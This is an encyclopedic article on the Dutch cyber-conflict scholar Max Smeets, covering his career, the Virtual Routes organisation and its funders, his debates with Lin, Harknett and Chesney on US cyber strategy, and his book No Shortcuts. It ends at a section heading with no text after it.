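# Max Smeets: Career and Research on Cyber Conflict

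## Education, research posts and the founding of Virtual Routes

Max Smeets is a Dutch political scientist who studies how states and criminal groups carry out hacking operations. He is a researcher at ETH Zurich, the Swiss technical university, and co-directs Virtual Routes, a British non-profit that does research and teaching on technology and security. He has written two books: *No Shortcuts*, on why states struggle to build military hacking forces, and *Ransom War*, on criminals who lock up their victims' data for money. In most of this work, he examines what an organisation needs before it can do serious harm by hacking, and why so many never get there. He explored an early version of this question as a fellow at New America, a Washington think tank, where he was working on a book about why cyber weapons spread and why some actors hold back. According to New America's *Max Smeets*, the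 research also addressed whether the spread is inevitable and how anyone might stop it.

Researchers classify hacking operations by purpose. Cyber espionage means breaking into computers to collect information, normally without the owner noticing. A cyber effect operation means breaking in to disrupt, damage or destroy something, for example by wiping a ministry's hard drives or switching off part of a power grid. Both begin with gaining access, so a defender who finds an intruder on the network often can't tell which is under way. Once inside, a spy wants to stay for years and leave everything working, while a saboteur has to understand the target well enough to break it at a chosen moment, and will often lose access by doing so. Either may get in with an exploit, which is code or a technique that uses a software flaw to gain access or more control. An exploit is called a zero-day if the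 software's maker doesn't yet know about the flaw, and so has had zero days to fix it. Zero-days are valuable because no patch exists, but much hacking requires only a stolen password or an old flaw that somebody forgot to patch.

### Degrees and posts

Smeets graduated summa cum laude from University College Roosevelt, part of Utrecht University in the Netherlands, with a BA in economics, politics and statistics. At Oxford he took an MPhil at Brasenose College and a DPhil (doctorate) at St John's College, both in international relations. These degrees appear in two profiles of him, *Dr Max Smeets* from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, and *Max Smeets* from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC). CISAC also says he worked in finance in London and Amsterdam before his academic career. Neither profile gives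 years for the degrees or for most of the posts that followed, so the dates have to be inferred from circumstantial evidence.

The best anchor is a speaker biography that USENIX, an association for computing researchers and engineers, published for a 2019 conference. At that point Smeets was a postdoctoral fellow at CISAC, a non-resident fellow at New America and a research associate at Oxford's Centre for Technology and Global Affairs. His time as a college lecturer at Keble College, Oxford, where he taught politics, was already over. So, apparently, were research positions at four other places:

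- Oxford's Cyber Studies Programme
- Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs
- CERI, the international studies centre at Sciences Po in Paris
- NATO's Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence in Tallinn

All of these therefore date from 2019 or earlier, though their order is unclear. Smeets may have reached Stanford by the summer of 2018, since CISAC lists journal articles he published that August and September. He was both a lecturer and a postdoc at CISAC. He also won the Amos Perlmutter Prize, an award for junior scholars, in 2018.

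He moved from Stanford to the Center for Security Studies at ETH Zurich, where he became a senior researcher. He moved after the 2019 conference and probably before the end of 2022. An undated biography from the Cyber Conflict Studies Association, *Max Smeets*, places him at ETH and running an organisation founded in August 2020, but does not mention *No Shortcuts*, which was published in 2022. The omission suggests that the biography predates the book, but it may not have been fully updated, so these dates are approximate.

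RUSI lists Smeets as co-director of Virtual Routes, managing editor of its magazine *Binding Hook*, and an associate fellow in RUSI's own Cyber and Tech group. It also lists research positions at ETH Zurich and at CISAC, at Stanford. CISAC now classes him as an affiliate and lists his Stanford fellowship and lectureship as past positions. New America also refers to his fellowship in the past tense. His Oxford research associateship appears in the older biographies but not in RUSI's, so it has probably lapsed.

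### From ECCRI to Virtual Routes

Virtual Routes, which Smeets co-directs, began as the European Cyber Conflict Research Initiative (ECCRI). It joined the register of charities for England and Wales on 10 August 2020. Smeets, James Shires and Monica Kaminska became trustees that day, according to the Charity Commission's *Virtual Routes Community*. Jasmin Stadler joined them on 25 July 2024. Smeets chairs the board, and a later copy of the register, the Charity Commission's *Trustees Virtual Routes Community*, lists the same four trustees. The Cyber Conflict Studies Association describes Smeets as a co-founder. Shires and Kaminska were probably the others, since they joined the board with him on the first day, but the register does not identify founders.

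ECCRI's legal purpose was and still is to advance public education about cyber conflict and statecraft. It started very small, taking in about £49,600 and spending about £5,500 in 2021.

In 2023 ECCRI's directors set up a second body, the European Cyber Conflict Research Incubator, as a community interest company, a British legal form for businesses that serve a social purpose. DevelopmentAid's *Virtual Ruotes* (the directory's misspelling), a profile that reads like the organisation's own account, describes the two bodies as legally independent. However, the company's founding articles name ECCRI, the charity, as its "asset-locked body", so the company's assets would pass to the charity if it dissolved. Cybil Portal's *The European Cyber Conflict Research Incubator CIC (ECCRI CIC)* also describes the company's assets as tied to the charity.

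Both bodies changed their names in 2024. The charity became Virtual Routes Community and the company became Virtual Routes Incubator, and in public they share the name Virtual Routes and a logo. According to DevelopmentAid's profile, they changed names because their work had spread beyond Europe and beyond cyber conflict, and had come to include much more than research. The change seems to have happened between June and October. The Blavatnik School of Government's *The Oxford Cyber Forum*, an announcement of a June 2024 event, uses the old name, while Shires signed Virtual Routes Community's *Annual Report and Financial Statements* (2023) under the new one on 29 October 2024. The charity also amended its constitution on 25 July, which may be when the name changed, though the register does not record the amendment's purpose.

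Smeets's title varies by source between co-founder, director and co-director, and these titles mostly belong to different years. The biographies from the Cyber Conflict Studies Association and CISAC list him as ECCRI's director, and CISAC's is recent enough to cite a book from 2023. ONE Conference's speaker page, *Max Smeets*, lists him as co-director of both ECCRI and the Incubator, and RUSI's *James Shires* gives Shires the same two titles. Both pages must date from between the Incubator's creation in 2023 and its renaming in 2024. Smeets was therefore director from ECCRI's early years until 2023 or 2024, and he and Shires have been co-directors since. The change most likely came with the founding of the Incubator, because DevelopmentAid's profile credits it to ECCRI's "directors", in the plural. Smeets has also chaired the charity's trustees throughout, which is a separate role.

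Before becoming co-director, Shires had been on the board for about three years while working first as an assistant professor in cybersecurity governance at Leiden University and then as a senior research fellow at Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute. He wrote *The Politics of Cybersecurity in the Middle East* (2021) and has also studied spyware regulation and hack-and-leak operations, in which intruders steal documents and publish them. Smeets and Shires were still co-directors in October 2026, when, according to Virtual Routes, both contributed to a study visit in Zug and Zurich that the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) organised for countries' national contact points on cybersecurity. In November, Shires briefed an OSCE working group in Vienna on AI and cybersecurity, according to Virtual Routes (2026).

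### Programmes and funders

The charity's oldest programmes are the European Cybersecurity Fellowship and a monthly online seminar. The fellowship takes people each year from government, civil society, universities, companies and journalism, and had fourteen fellows in 2023–24 and fifteen in 2024–25. Fellows attend workshops on subjects such as EU cyber policy, content moderation and technical analysis, and get help with writing for policymakers. At the seminar, researchers present unfinished work for an hour. It explicitly welcomes junior scholars who lack a local network in what is still a young field. More recently, Virtual Routes has added a programme for doctoral students, whose 2026 group met in Maastricht that November, according to its *The 2026 European Cybersecurity PhD Accelerator retreat in Maastricht* (2026).

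The charity also brings officials and researchers together. In March 2023 it held a roundtable in London on the role of cyber operations in the war in Ukraine, following one in Tallinn the year before, and published a report of the discussion. The British government's National Cyber Security Centre helped pay for it. In June 2024 the charity held a larger event, the Oxford Cyber Forum, in partnership with Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government and NATO. The forum was partly open to the public, and its themes included the wars in Ukraine and Gaza.

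The charity's income was £119,677 in 2023 and £134,840 in 2024. A single government grant provided £94,888 of the 2024 income, or about 70%, according to the Charity Commission's *Charity overview Virtual Routes Community*. The grant probably came from UK Research and Innovation, the state research funder, which pays for the charity's part in REMIT, a four-year project coordinated by Maastricht University. Virtual Routes leads the project's research on economic and social factors that shape how governments regulate technology. The other partners are in EU countries, but the charity's share of the funding comes from the UK government because Brexit left it outside the EU, according to Virtual Routes Community's *Annual Report and Financial Statements* (2024).

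These accounts leave out the Incubator, which works with Google. In November 2023 Google announced a $10 million programme to train cybersecurity students in Europe (Hill, 2023, *Google pledges $10 million to train cyber security students across Europe*). The money comes through Google.org, the company's philanthropic arm. Google's *A $10 million program to train students in cybersecurity across Europe* describes a plan to fund eight universities in eight countries, each of which would run at least two seminars over two years. The students need no previous experience. Each has to help at least two local organisations improve their defences, for a total of 3,200 organisations if the expected 1,600 students take part. The Incubator's job was to write the curriculum and train the universities to teach it. Google paid for the curriculum to be written, and any academic institution may use it free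 of charge.

The programme has since grown. Google's *$15 million to support hands-on cybersecurity education* puts the commitment at $15 million and lists twenty universities, including some in South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Transilvania University of Brașov's *UNITBV* (2025) describes a plan in Romania for a hundred students, from one of the listed universities and a partner university in Timișoara, to serve 125 local organisations. Google's announcements do not make clear how the $15 million is divided between Virtual Routes and the universities. Google.org also supports a second Incubator programme, which offers free security services and grants of up to €10,000 to organisations that provide essential local services. fundsforNGOs, a listing site, gave the application deadline as 31 March 2026.

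*Binding Hook*, the magazine that Smeets edits, launched in November 2023 after about five months of preparation. It publishes short analysis and opinion by researchers and practitioners on digital technology and security, with a focus on Europe. Its best-known partner so far is the Munich Security Conference, the annual meeting of defence and foreign policy officials. Together they ran an essay competition on how AI will affect cybersecurity and what policymakers should do about it. *MSC announces AI-Cybersecurity Essay Prize Competition* gave a deadline of 2 January 2025. Google sponsored the competition, according to *Sebastian Garcia wins 5th place in AI cybersecurity essay competition*, published by the prizewinner's university, Czech Technical University.

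AI has since taken up more and more of the programme. Virtual Routes now runs a summer course for graduate students on AI and cybersecurity, and it devoted its whole autumn and winter 2026 colloquium series to AI. Virtual Routes' *The role of AI in global politics and security* (2026) covers topics including autonomous cyber operations, open-source software communities, the leading AI labs and China's efforts to build frontier models.

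In October 2026, the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, a private American foundation, awarded Virtual Routes $1.25 million over three years to set up an Emerging Technology and Security Observatory. The observatory will study what new technologies mean for international security. In a posting titled *Program Director*, Virtual Routes advertised for someone to lead it. The grant averages a little over $400,000 a year, more than twice the charity's total income in 2024.

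Google's role matters to readers of Virtual Routes' publications because Google sells security products and AI models and has a commercial interest in how governments regulate them. This is a minor concern for research on military hacking forces but a larger one for the work on AI and security, a subject on which Google has funded an essay prize. The seminars raise a milder concern, since they come with donated Google security keys and optional training from Google employees in one of the company's account-protection services. Virtual Routes organised the programme's opening event at Google's security centre in Málaga in December 2024, according to Fondazione Mondo Digitale's *Network Cybersecurity Event*. None of this is evidence that Google has shaped a conclusion, but a sponsor can influence research by choosing which questions to fund. Virtual Routes would also find a funder of this size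 hard to replace, since it has between two and ten employees, according to DevelopmentAid.

The publicly recorded safeguards for Virtual Routes' independence are fairly weak. In its DevelopmentAid profile, the organisation commits itself to "independent, objective, and thorough research" but gives no mechanism for ensuring it. The Charity Commission records that the charity has a conflict-of-interest policy for its trustees and does not pay them. Those rules guard against personal gain, but they don't establish whether a sponsor may propose topics or see drafts. They also cover the charity, while Google's training programmes run through the company. The Hewlett grant probably does more for independence than the commitment or the trustee rules, since it gives Virtual Routes a second large source of money from a funder with no products to sell.

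## Early articles and the debates with Lin, Harknett and Chesney

During his doctorate and for some years afterwards, Smeets studied how offensive hacking capabilities spread from state to state. Officials had long given confident estimates of how many countries could launch cyber attacks. Some said well over thirty and others said more, but they didn't explain how they had counted. In Global Policy's *#ScholarSunday with Max Smeets*, an interview from his time at Stanford, he compared these estimates to early forecasts about nuclear weapons. Both seemed to be based on the assumption of a domino effect, in which one state acquires the capability and the rest follow. He concluded that the world was not on the brink of "mass cyber proliferation".

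He approached the question using three models that the political scientist Scott Sagan proposed to explain why states seek nuclear weapons. In the security model, a government wants the bomb because it faces a threat. In the domestic politics model, officers, scientists or politicians push for the bomb because the programme would bring them money or influence. In the symbolism model, the government wants it for prestige. Smeets used all three to explain why governments set up cyber commands, which are military organisations with a mandate to conduct cyber operations. A government that sets up a command for prestige has less reason to make it effective than one that feels threatened, so the number of cyber commands could be a poor guide to how many states can do serious damage.

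Smeets was careful about the nuclear comparison. Non-state actors play a much bigger part in hacking than in nuclear weapons, and he gave the example of the Russian government, which relies on criminals and "patriotic" hackers for some of its operations. States don't acquire nuclear arsenals that way, which weakens the analogy. The example also raises a problem for his conclusion, because a state that can borrow hackers may not need to build much of an organisation itself.

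### Why cyberweapons don't keep

Smeets was a doctoral candidate when he wrote *A Matter of Time*, which the *Journal of Strategic Studies* published online in 2017 and in print in 2018. The article won the journal's Amos Perlmutter Prize. It is about what he calls the transitory nature of cyberweapons, meaning that they give an attacker only a temporary ability to get into a system and cause harm.

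The reason is a cyberweapon's life cycle. Somebody finds a flaw, writes an exploit for it, gains access to a target and delivers a payload, the part of the code that does the damage. The defenders can then start to respond. Hall and Rowe write in *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* that defenders have to detect the attack, find the flaw, work out how the code operates, then write and install a patch. The attacker can keep using the exploit until the defenders finish.

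Suppose a cyber command uses an exploit for a rival defence ministry's mail software to wipe the ministry's disks. Staff notice that morning, investigators trace the flaw, and the software's maker releases a patch. After one attack, the exploit no longer works against the ministry or any other target that installs the patch, whereas an artillery shell in a depot still works after the enemy has examined another one.

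In *A Matter of Time*, Smeets offers six propositions to explain why some cyberweapons last much longer than others. He attributes part of the variation to the type of vulnerability, the access and the payload, and the rest to the characteristics of the attacker and the defender. A defender who patches slowly keeps an old exploit useful. In 2017, the North Korean ransomware WannaCry locked data on more than 200,000 computers with an exploit that a group called the Shadow Brokers had already made public.

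Smeets thought that this transitoriness favours great powers, presumably because they can afford to replace what they lose, and that it changes states' incentives to cooperate on offensive operations. He thought it might also help explain why states have used cyberweapons so much less than espionage tools. The most practical consequence is that replacements are hard to budget for. Defence planners usually model a conventional weapon as deteriorating gradually, so they can estimate roughly when it will need replacing and what that will cost. But an exploit may work perfectly until someone discovers it, and then lose most of its value. Smeets therefore recommended more flexible budgets and hiring procedures for cyber programmes. He compared the pressure to use an exploit before it expires to having a piece of salmon that goes off tomorrow, which you're more likely to eat today, although it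 is much harder to tell when an exploit will expire.

Evidence on the life spans of exploits gives weaker support than one might expect for calling cyberweapons "transitory". In *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal*, a Council on Foreign Relations essay adapted from his first book, Smeets cites research from the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, which found that a zero-day exploit goes undiscovered for seven years on average. A given stockpile decays slowly, with other people discovering and disclosing almost 6% of the flaws within a year. But life spans vary widely. About a quarter of exploits last no more than a year and a half, and another quarter last more than nine and a half years. An agency can't tell in advance which of its exploits will be short-lived, so the argument for flexible budgets still holds. The broader claim that cyberweapons are short-lived seems strongest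 for exploits used in conspicuous, destructive attacks, and weaker for those that an agency stores or uses sparingly.

Agencies can also manage the risk. The US National Security Agency (NSA) built a tool called FOXACID that matched exploits to targets, saving the most valuable for the most important targets and using less valuable ones where detection was likely. Buying exploits makes this harder. If a broker has sold the same exploit to several agencies, one careless agency can expose it, which gives each of them a reason to use it quickly. Even so, Smeets notes that mature cyber commands and intelligence agencies mostly use known exploits, so losing a zero-day may matter less to them than the attention it gets suggests.

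He soon dropped the word "cyberweapon", telling Global Policy that he did not use it in his forthcoming publications. He didn't say why. The word arguably never fit his argument well, since he was describing how the ability to get into somebody else's system expires.

### What are offensive capabilities for?

At Stanford, Smeets began writing with Herbert Lin, a physicist by training who had worked on defence policy for the House Armed Services Committee. Their paper for the 2018 edition of CyCon, an annual conference on cyber conflict in Tallinn, asked how hacking might change what states can do with military power. *Offensive Cyber Capabilities* considers four uses:

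- **Deterrence**, or discouraging an attack by threatening a response. Lin and Smeets thought cyber capabilities were not very good for this unless the state making the threat already had a credible reputation.
- **Compellence**, or forcing an adversary to change course. They were more positive here. A victim can give in without losing face if the public never learns of the attack, and an attacker who can reverse the damage has something to offer in return for compliance.
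- **Defence**, where hacking gives a state another way to strike first against a threat.
- **"Swaggering"**, or showing off for prestige. They found the value unclear, since there is little to show and it may not last.

In 2018, Smeets was more optimistic about offensive cyber operations than his later reputation might suggest. In his sole-authored article *The Strategic Promise of Offensive Cyber Operations*, he found that they could provide significant strategic value because they give leaders more options. This is compatible with thinking that few states can carry them out well.

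By then the United States was changing how it used its own capabilities. From 2011 to 2016 it had followed a policy of restraint and tried to deter its adversaries. In 2018 US Cyber Command published a "vision" built around persistent engagement, which means continuously contesting adversaries in cyberspace instead of relying on deterrence. The Department of Defense also adopted "defend forward", under which US forces act outside their own networks, close to where an attack begins. The shift rested on the view that rivals were doing serious harm through many operations, each short of an armed attack.

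Lin and Smeets (2018), in *What Is Absent From the U.S. Cyber Command 'Vision'*, broadly accepted that diagnosis but found a lot missing from the plan. Their main objection was that more power in cyberspace would not necessarily make the United States more secure. Some supporters had said that things might get worse before they got better, and Lin and Smeets asked why and when they would improve. The document did not contain the word "escalation". It also did not address deterrence, which they thought the country still needed against rare but very destructive attacks, and it barely connected offence with the defence of American networks. They also worried about overreach, pointing out that Muhammad Ali won 56 of his 61 professional fights but would not have done so by fighting everyone at once.

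Lin and Smeets developed the argument in a chapter for *Bytes, Bombs, and Spies*, which Lin edited with Amy Zegart. CISAC's *An outcome-based analysis of US cyber strategy of persistence and defense forward* previews the chapter. They sort possible futures by whether the United States becomes more or less powerful relative to its adversaries and whether cyberspace becomes more or less stable. The best outcome for Washington is more power and more stability. Things would get worse before improving only if Cyber Command became better at its job or adversaries became more hostile for a while and then calmed down. Lin and Smeets found it plausible that Cyber Command would improve, but thought adversaries were more likely to adapt than to give up. They also did not expect the new strategy to deter adversaries through fear. General Paul Nakasone had agreed with a senator at his confirmation hearing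 to lead the NSA that America's adversaries "don't fear us".

The United States could also become more powerful while cyberspace became less stable. Foreign officials who wanted a bigger cyber command could use the American strategy to lobby for one, as in Sagan's domestic politics model. American success might also provoke trouble, which Lin and Smeets compared to the Islamic State reportedly seeking recruits for attacks in Europe as it lost territory in the Middle East. In the worst case, the United States would take on too many opponents and become less powerful, and cyberspace would become less stable.

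The article outlines what could happen, with rough judgements about likelihood. It acknowledges an important gap, its insufficient attention to the risks of leaving the old policy in place. Defenders of persistent engagement have emphasized this point.

### Friction with allies

Smeets's most distinctive contribution to this debate concerned US allies. A hacker in Moscow rarely attacks Washington directly. The traffic may run through a rented server in Denmark or a router in Nairobi, so an American unit trying to stop the attack near its source may have to disrupt a machine in a third country. Smeets (2019) argued in *Cyber Command's Strategy Risks Friction With Allies* that the United States could lose its allies' trust by doing this.

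US military doctrine divides cyberspace into blue, red and grey. Blue covers the networks that the United States and its partners protect, red covers those an adversary controls, and grey is everything else. These colours don't follow national borders. If Russian military intelligence controls a server in the Netherlands, that server is red, so a US commander could disrupt machines on allied soil without leaving red space.

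American spies had operated in other countries' networks for years, as Smeets acknowledged, but mostly to watch or to pass through on the way to a target. Under the new strategy, Cyber Command would disrupt systems there. He knew of one precedent, in which US operators had wiped Islamic State propaganda from a server in Germany. They notified the German government in some way but did not ask for its consent, which caused considerable frustration. Smeets understood why Cyber Command wanted to move fast, since an opportunity could vanish before two governments finished talking. But he worried that adversaries would deliberately route attacks through the allies most likely to object. Russia, for example, could then either operate undisturbed or provoke a dispute between the United States and an ally.

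He wrote that commentators had so far ignored the problem, though The Cipher Brief, a national security outlet, had already carried a warning in 2018 about active defence in the networks of friendly nations. Smeets worked the argument out in more detail, and later warned that US operations might also disrupt an ally's intelligence gathering and that other countries might adopt persistent engagement and cite the American example. He suggested a NATO memorandum of understanding on cyber operations as one remedy.

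Supporters of the strategy had a chance to answer in August 2019, at a workshop in Amsterdam that Smeets convened with Robert Chesney, a law professor at the University of Texas at Austin. *A Transatlantic Dialogue on Military Cyber Operations* (Chesney, Smeets and Kaminska, 2019) records the argument that persistent engagement is primarily defensive because it aims to stop hostile campaigns before they reach American networks. Panellists also debated whether it might be less risky than the previous inaction. Nakasone, by then head of Cyber Command as well as the NSA, and Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon cyber official, later argued more firmly that "inaction poses its own risks" and that the question was how to act, not whether, as quoted by the defence website War on the Rocks. They also promised to assess the risks carefully before each operation.

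That reply is better on escalation than on allies, because a defensive purpose doesn't settle who decides what happens to a server in Germany. The stronger answer is that Cyber Command can work with allies' consent. In autumn 2020, it sent a team to Estonia for about six weeks on what it calls a "hunt forward" mission. According to Janes, a defence publisher, the team studied Russian techniques there and compared them with those used in the United States. Smeets had already accepted that such operations could work with a willing ally. His objection concerns unwilling allies, and neither the Estonian mission nor a general promise to assess risk addresses it.

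### Campaigns with Harknett

Smeets next wrote with Richard Harknett, a University of Cincinnati political scientist who had helped develop the strategy Smeets had been criticising. Harknett had been the first scholar-in-residence at Cyber Command and the NSA, which consulted him on the concepts associated with persistent engagement. Writing in Lawfare in March 2018, he had welcomed the vision as a "significant evolution" in strategic thinking.

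In *Cyber campaigns and strategic outcomes* (2020), Harknett and Smeets argue that scholars had spent too long debating whether "cyberwar" would ever happen. Sceptics such as Thomas Rid and Erik Gartzke were probably right that hacking is a poor substitute for force, but states may be able to gain on their rivals without war or coercion. Harknett and Smeets define a cyber campaign as a series of coordinated operations over time whose cumulative outcome leads to strategic advantage, by which they mean a shift in the distribution of power towards the state running it. One theft from a defence contractor may achieve little, but thefts from contractors in several countries could together let a state leap ahead in missile defence.

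Their main example is China. They write that China could pass for the most peaceful of the cyber powers if judged only by disruptive or destructive attacks abroad, but looks very different once theft is included. Chinese hackers took almost 22 million records of current and former government employees and 5.6 million people's fingerprints from the US Office of Personnel Management. China could combine those with medical data from the insurer Anthem, travel records from United Airlines and bookings from Marriott to track American officials and perhaps identify their contacts.

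One objection is that stealing information is much easier than using it. Work by Andrea and Mauro Gilli suggests that China gained relatively little from the huge amount of F-35 fighter data it stole, because modern weapons are so hard to copy. Harknett and Smeets reply that even this theft had some value. China made its own fighter less visible to radar from the front, and Lockheed Martin had to rewrite software and redesign antennas. They add that a thief may want to learn how to defeat a weapon rather than build one.

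All this makes it plausible that campaigns can shift the balance of power, but the article doesn't measure this or separate the effect of hacking from that of China's investment and legal access to technology. The definition of a campaign is also loose. It allows for different groups with varying degrees of coordination, so an analyst could count unrelated breaches as one campaign after the fact. Harknett and Smeets partly anticipate these problems by calling China a heuristic case and distinguishing a state's strategic intent from its success.

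The article mostly fits with Smeets's doubts about what states can do. Those doubts are about cyber effect operations, while the gains in the China case come almost entirely from espionage by one of the most capable states. Harknett and Smeets also say that only a few well-resourced actors can carry out the most demanding operations. And since they say they are not evaluating policies, Smeets could accept the article's account of the problem and still doubt Cyber Command's solution.

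The article with Harknett fits less well with Smeets's other work in two respects. With Lin, Smeets had argued that cyber capabilities were useful for compellence, whereas with Harknett he agreed that they "do not serve well as coercive instruments". In the interview with Global Policy, he had also complained that scholars relied on the "nature" of cyberspace when they should be studying organisations. Yet the article with Harknett bases its explanation on the nature of cyberspace, particularly the idea that interconnection keeps rivals in constant contact. It does discuss organisations in a footnote, which sounds much more like Smeets's other work, saying that long-term theft of intellectual property needs a sizeable apparatus to turn stolen material into something useful.

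### The intelligence contest

Harknett and Smeets were also answering Joshua Rovner, a political scientist who holds that competition in cyberspace is an intelligence contest. On this view, states are mostly using new tools to steal secrets, sabotage rivals and undermine their institutions, as spy services have always done. Gartzke and Jon Lindsay similarly argue that hacking expands the scope of covert action but that its dependence on deception limits what it can achieve.

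The main opposing argument is about scale. Michael Warner accepts that covert action used to operate at the margins of world politics, but thinks states can now run so much of it, so continuously, that small effects add up to strategic ones. Harknett and Smeets agree, and call the result a difference in kind. Their best-known example, stealing personnel files to find out who is meeting whom, doesn't help them much because it is classic counter-intelligence, and Rovner could cite it to support his own view. North Korea's theft from Bangladesh's central bank, which came up at the Amsterdam workshop, supports their argument better. Its purpose was to make up for sanctions, and stealing money to fund a government isn't obviously part of an intelligence contest.

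The label affects what governments should try to do. Gavin Wilde, writing for the Carnegie Endowment about Russian operations against Ukrainian civilian life, suggests treating such attacks as largely inevitable and recoverable products of an intelligence contest. He thinks governments may lose a lot by treating them as something the military can deter, and puts more weight on civilian resilience. On Harknett and Smeets's view, a government that relies on resilience alone could steadily lose ground without suffering a dramatic attack.

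Smeets and Chesney edited a book about Rovner's argument, *Deter, Disrupt, or Deceive* (2023), published by Georgetown University Press. Smeets helped to publicise the argument but has not adopted it. The work under his own name is mostly at odds with it, although his early observation that states use espionage tools far more than cyberweapons is what Rovner would expect.

The two also edited *Cyberspace and Instability* with James Shires, which Edinburgh University Press published the same year, according to No Name Podcast. The book is about stability, which was half of the problem Smeets and Lin set out in 2018 when they asked whether American power and a stable cyberspace would go together. The US government has largely gone ahead without an answer. RUSI's *Brief, Bold and Beautiful?* describes persistent engagement as integral to defence cyber strategy under Biden and finds the same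 approach in the second Trump administration, along with a growing consensus that the United States should worry less about escalation. Scholars still disagree about the strategy. Eight years after it began, sceptics writing in Lawfare doubted that more military hacking would make cyberspace more stable, and suspected that the theory appealed to people largely because it described recent conflict well.

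## No Shortcuts: why most states struggle to build a cyber force

Smeets's first book, *No Shortcuts*, is about military cyber commands that can do very little. When it came out in May 2022, over 40 states had publicly set up some sort of military cyber command and at least a dozen more were planning to, according to *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought*, an essay Smeets (2022) based on the book. Yet he found only seven states that had carried out cyber effect operations. Jake Sepich lists them in American University's *Book Review* as the United States, China, Russia, the United Kingdom, North Korea, Iran and Israel.

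Some of the gap is by choice, because a government may doubt that an operation would achieve much, or think it would break the law or a norm it cares about. Smeets accepts these reasons but gives more weight to organisation. A government can set up a command fairly easily, but making it work takes years, money and people that most governments haven't committed.

He sorts states by the resources they have and the constraints they operate under. Peter Pijpers, a colonel at the Netherlands Defence Academy, reproduces the typology in his review, Militaire Spectator's *No Shortcuts* (2023), with these examples:

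| | Few constraints | Heavy constraints |
|---|---|---|
| **Ample resources** | Loose cannon (Russia) | Gentle giant (the United States until 2018) |
| **Scarce resources** | Troublemaker (North Korea) | Paper tiger (the Netherlands and many other European states) |

Smeets claims that a heavily constrained command can't produce strategic effects, however well funded it is. Constraints also affect the kind of operation a state attempts. According to Sepich, a troublemaker can start with its tools and attack whatever they work on, while a constrained state has to start with a target, then learn the system, build something that works on it and limit the damage to everyone else.

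### A chosen target at a chosen time

In *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, a Hear This Idea podcast interview from around the start of 2025, Smeets explains the difference by comparing two handbag thefts. Stealing a handbag from a parked car on a dark, quiet street takes a hammer. To steal one from a particular car at two in the afternoon, while somebody is driving it, the thief has to find the car, get close to it and be sure of success, especially if other people's plans depend on the theft.

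Suppose, for illustration, that a hacking operation has five steps and the team has an 80% chance of completing each one. The whole operation will then succeed about one time in three. An attacker who tries it on a hundred organisations, without caring which are hurt, can expect about 33 successes, but one who needs to stop a particular power station on a particular morning will probably fail. Smeets thinks a single hacking course is enough preparation for the indiscriminate kind of attack.

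His main example of the difficult kind is Stuxnet, malware that destroyed centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and was allegedly the work of the United States and Israel. The target was operational technology, meaning computer systems that run physical processes, so the attackers had to understand the plant as well as the code. They mapped the plant, rebuilt it with centrifuges that had belonged to Gaddafi's Libya, and repeatedly tested their code on the copy. The work required both nuclear scientists and hackers. A Dutch agent posing as a mechanic collected intelligence on the real centrifuges. The damage looked like a series of accidents, and Iran fired some of its own scientists for incompetence.

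Even with all this preparation, Stuxnet escaped and infected computers around the world, including in the United States. It did not set off its destructive code there, but the owners still had to pay for the clean-up.

Stuxnet also fits the typology poorly. It needed presidential approval and the work of many lawyers, in years when the typology classes the United States as a gentle giant, yet it achieved its makers' aims. Smeets could reply that his claim is about cyber commands and that Stuxnet began under George W. Bush, before the United States had one. But the case suggests that heavy constraints make such operations rare but not impossible, at least for a state with American resources.

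### The five elements of PETIO

Smeets breaks an offensive capability down into people, exploits, toolset, infrastructure and organisational structure, or PETIO for short.

Smeets ranks people first. A command needs staff to find flaws, write code, test it and run the operation. It also needs linguists, analysts who know the target country, and "targeteers" who propose targets and estimate collateral damage. Strategists have to work out what an operation is for, since US Cyber Command could successfully wipe an Iranian oil company's server without changing Iranian policy. A command also needs lawyers. In Operation Glowing Symphony, US Cyber Command's 2016 effort to disrupt the Islamic State's use of the internet, legal experts helped to settle the mission checklist, the authorisation process and the plan for notifying others.

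Building a skilled workforce takes time. Some governments think six weeks of training is enough, while others have settled on at least a year. Training courses are hard to design because some of the best hackers learned partly by playing around as children. Skills also fade, which Smeets compares to trying to make a graph in Stata, a statistics program, for the first time since graduate school. Armies like routine because it makes people predictable and keeps them within the law, but hacking depends on doing something the other side doesn't expect.

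Smeets calls exploits perhaps the least important element, though they get most of the attention. Besides zero-days, there are exploits for flaws that the maker knows about but hasn't fixed, and for flaws that the maker has fixed but some users haven't patched. Most military operations rely on known flaws, which are in good supply. Vendors of industrial control systems take 150 days on average to produce a patch, and their customers can be slow to install it. Smeets cites Rob Joyce, who ran the NSA's hacking unit and said that persistence and focus would get an attacker into any large network without zero-days. Joyce thought it mattered more to know the network better than its owners do. That takes skilled people, whose skills remain useful after a particular exploit stops working.

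WannaCry and NotPetya are the obvious counterexamples. NotPetya was a Russian attack on Ukraine in 2017 that spread worldwide, did billions of dollars in damage and hit Russian organisations too. Both attacks used leaked American code, and Smeets agrees that they would probably have done much less harm without it. A very good exploit can therefore matter enormously to an attacker who wants to cause widespread damage. It matters less for the precise operations that constrained commands want to run, so Smeets's ranking is best read as advice for those commands.

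The toolset is the supporting software that makes an exploit usable. Much of it already exists, so a basic set needn't cost much. Problems arise when operators use a tool on an unfamiliar system. Smeets quotes the security expert Dan Geer, who thinks that knowing what a tool will encounter, and how to handle it, is harder than finding a flaw.

Infrastructure includes the servers and domain names that a team uses to run an operation and generally has to abandon after a failure. Fancy Bear, a Russian hacking group, spent more than $95,000, a small sum for a state, on infrastructure for its campaign against people involved in the 2016 US presidential election. Smeets thinks people talk too little about the infrastructure a command needs before an operation and keeps afterwards, such as databases of possible targets and a cyber range, which is a practice network that imitates a real one.

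The other elements of a cyber force depend on organisational structure. A command can hire well and still fail if it gives its staff no way to develop and no reason to stay. Closer integration with an intelligence service helps, but Smeets worries that other states would feel threatened and break into the command's networks for early warning. Sepich doubts that this would lead to escalation. He points out that bombs work against any enemy, whereas cyber tools must be built for a particular network, and a frightened state may not manage to build them. This is a better reply to the fear of a race to attack than to Smeets's worry, because breaking in for early warning is espionage, which far more states can do. Sepich is more convincing when he adds that large states have little reason to fear integration in small ones.

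### Commands that can't practise

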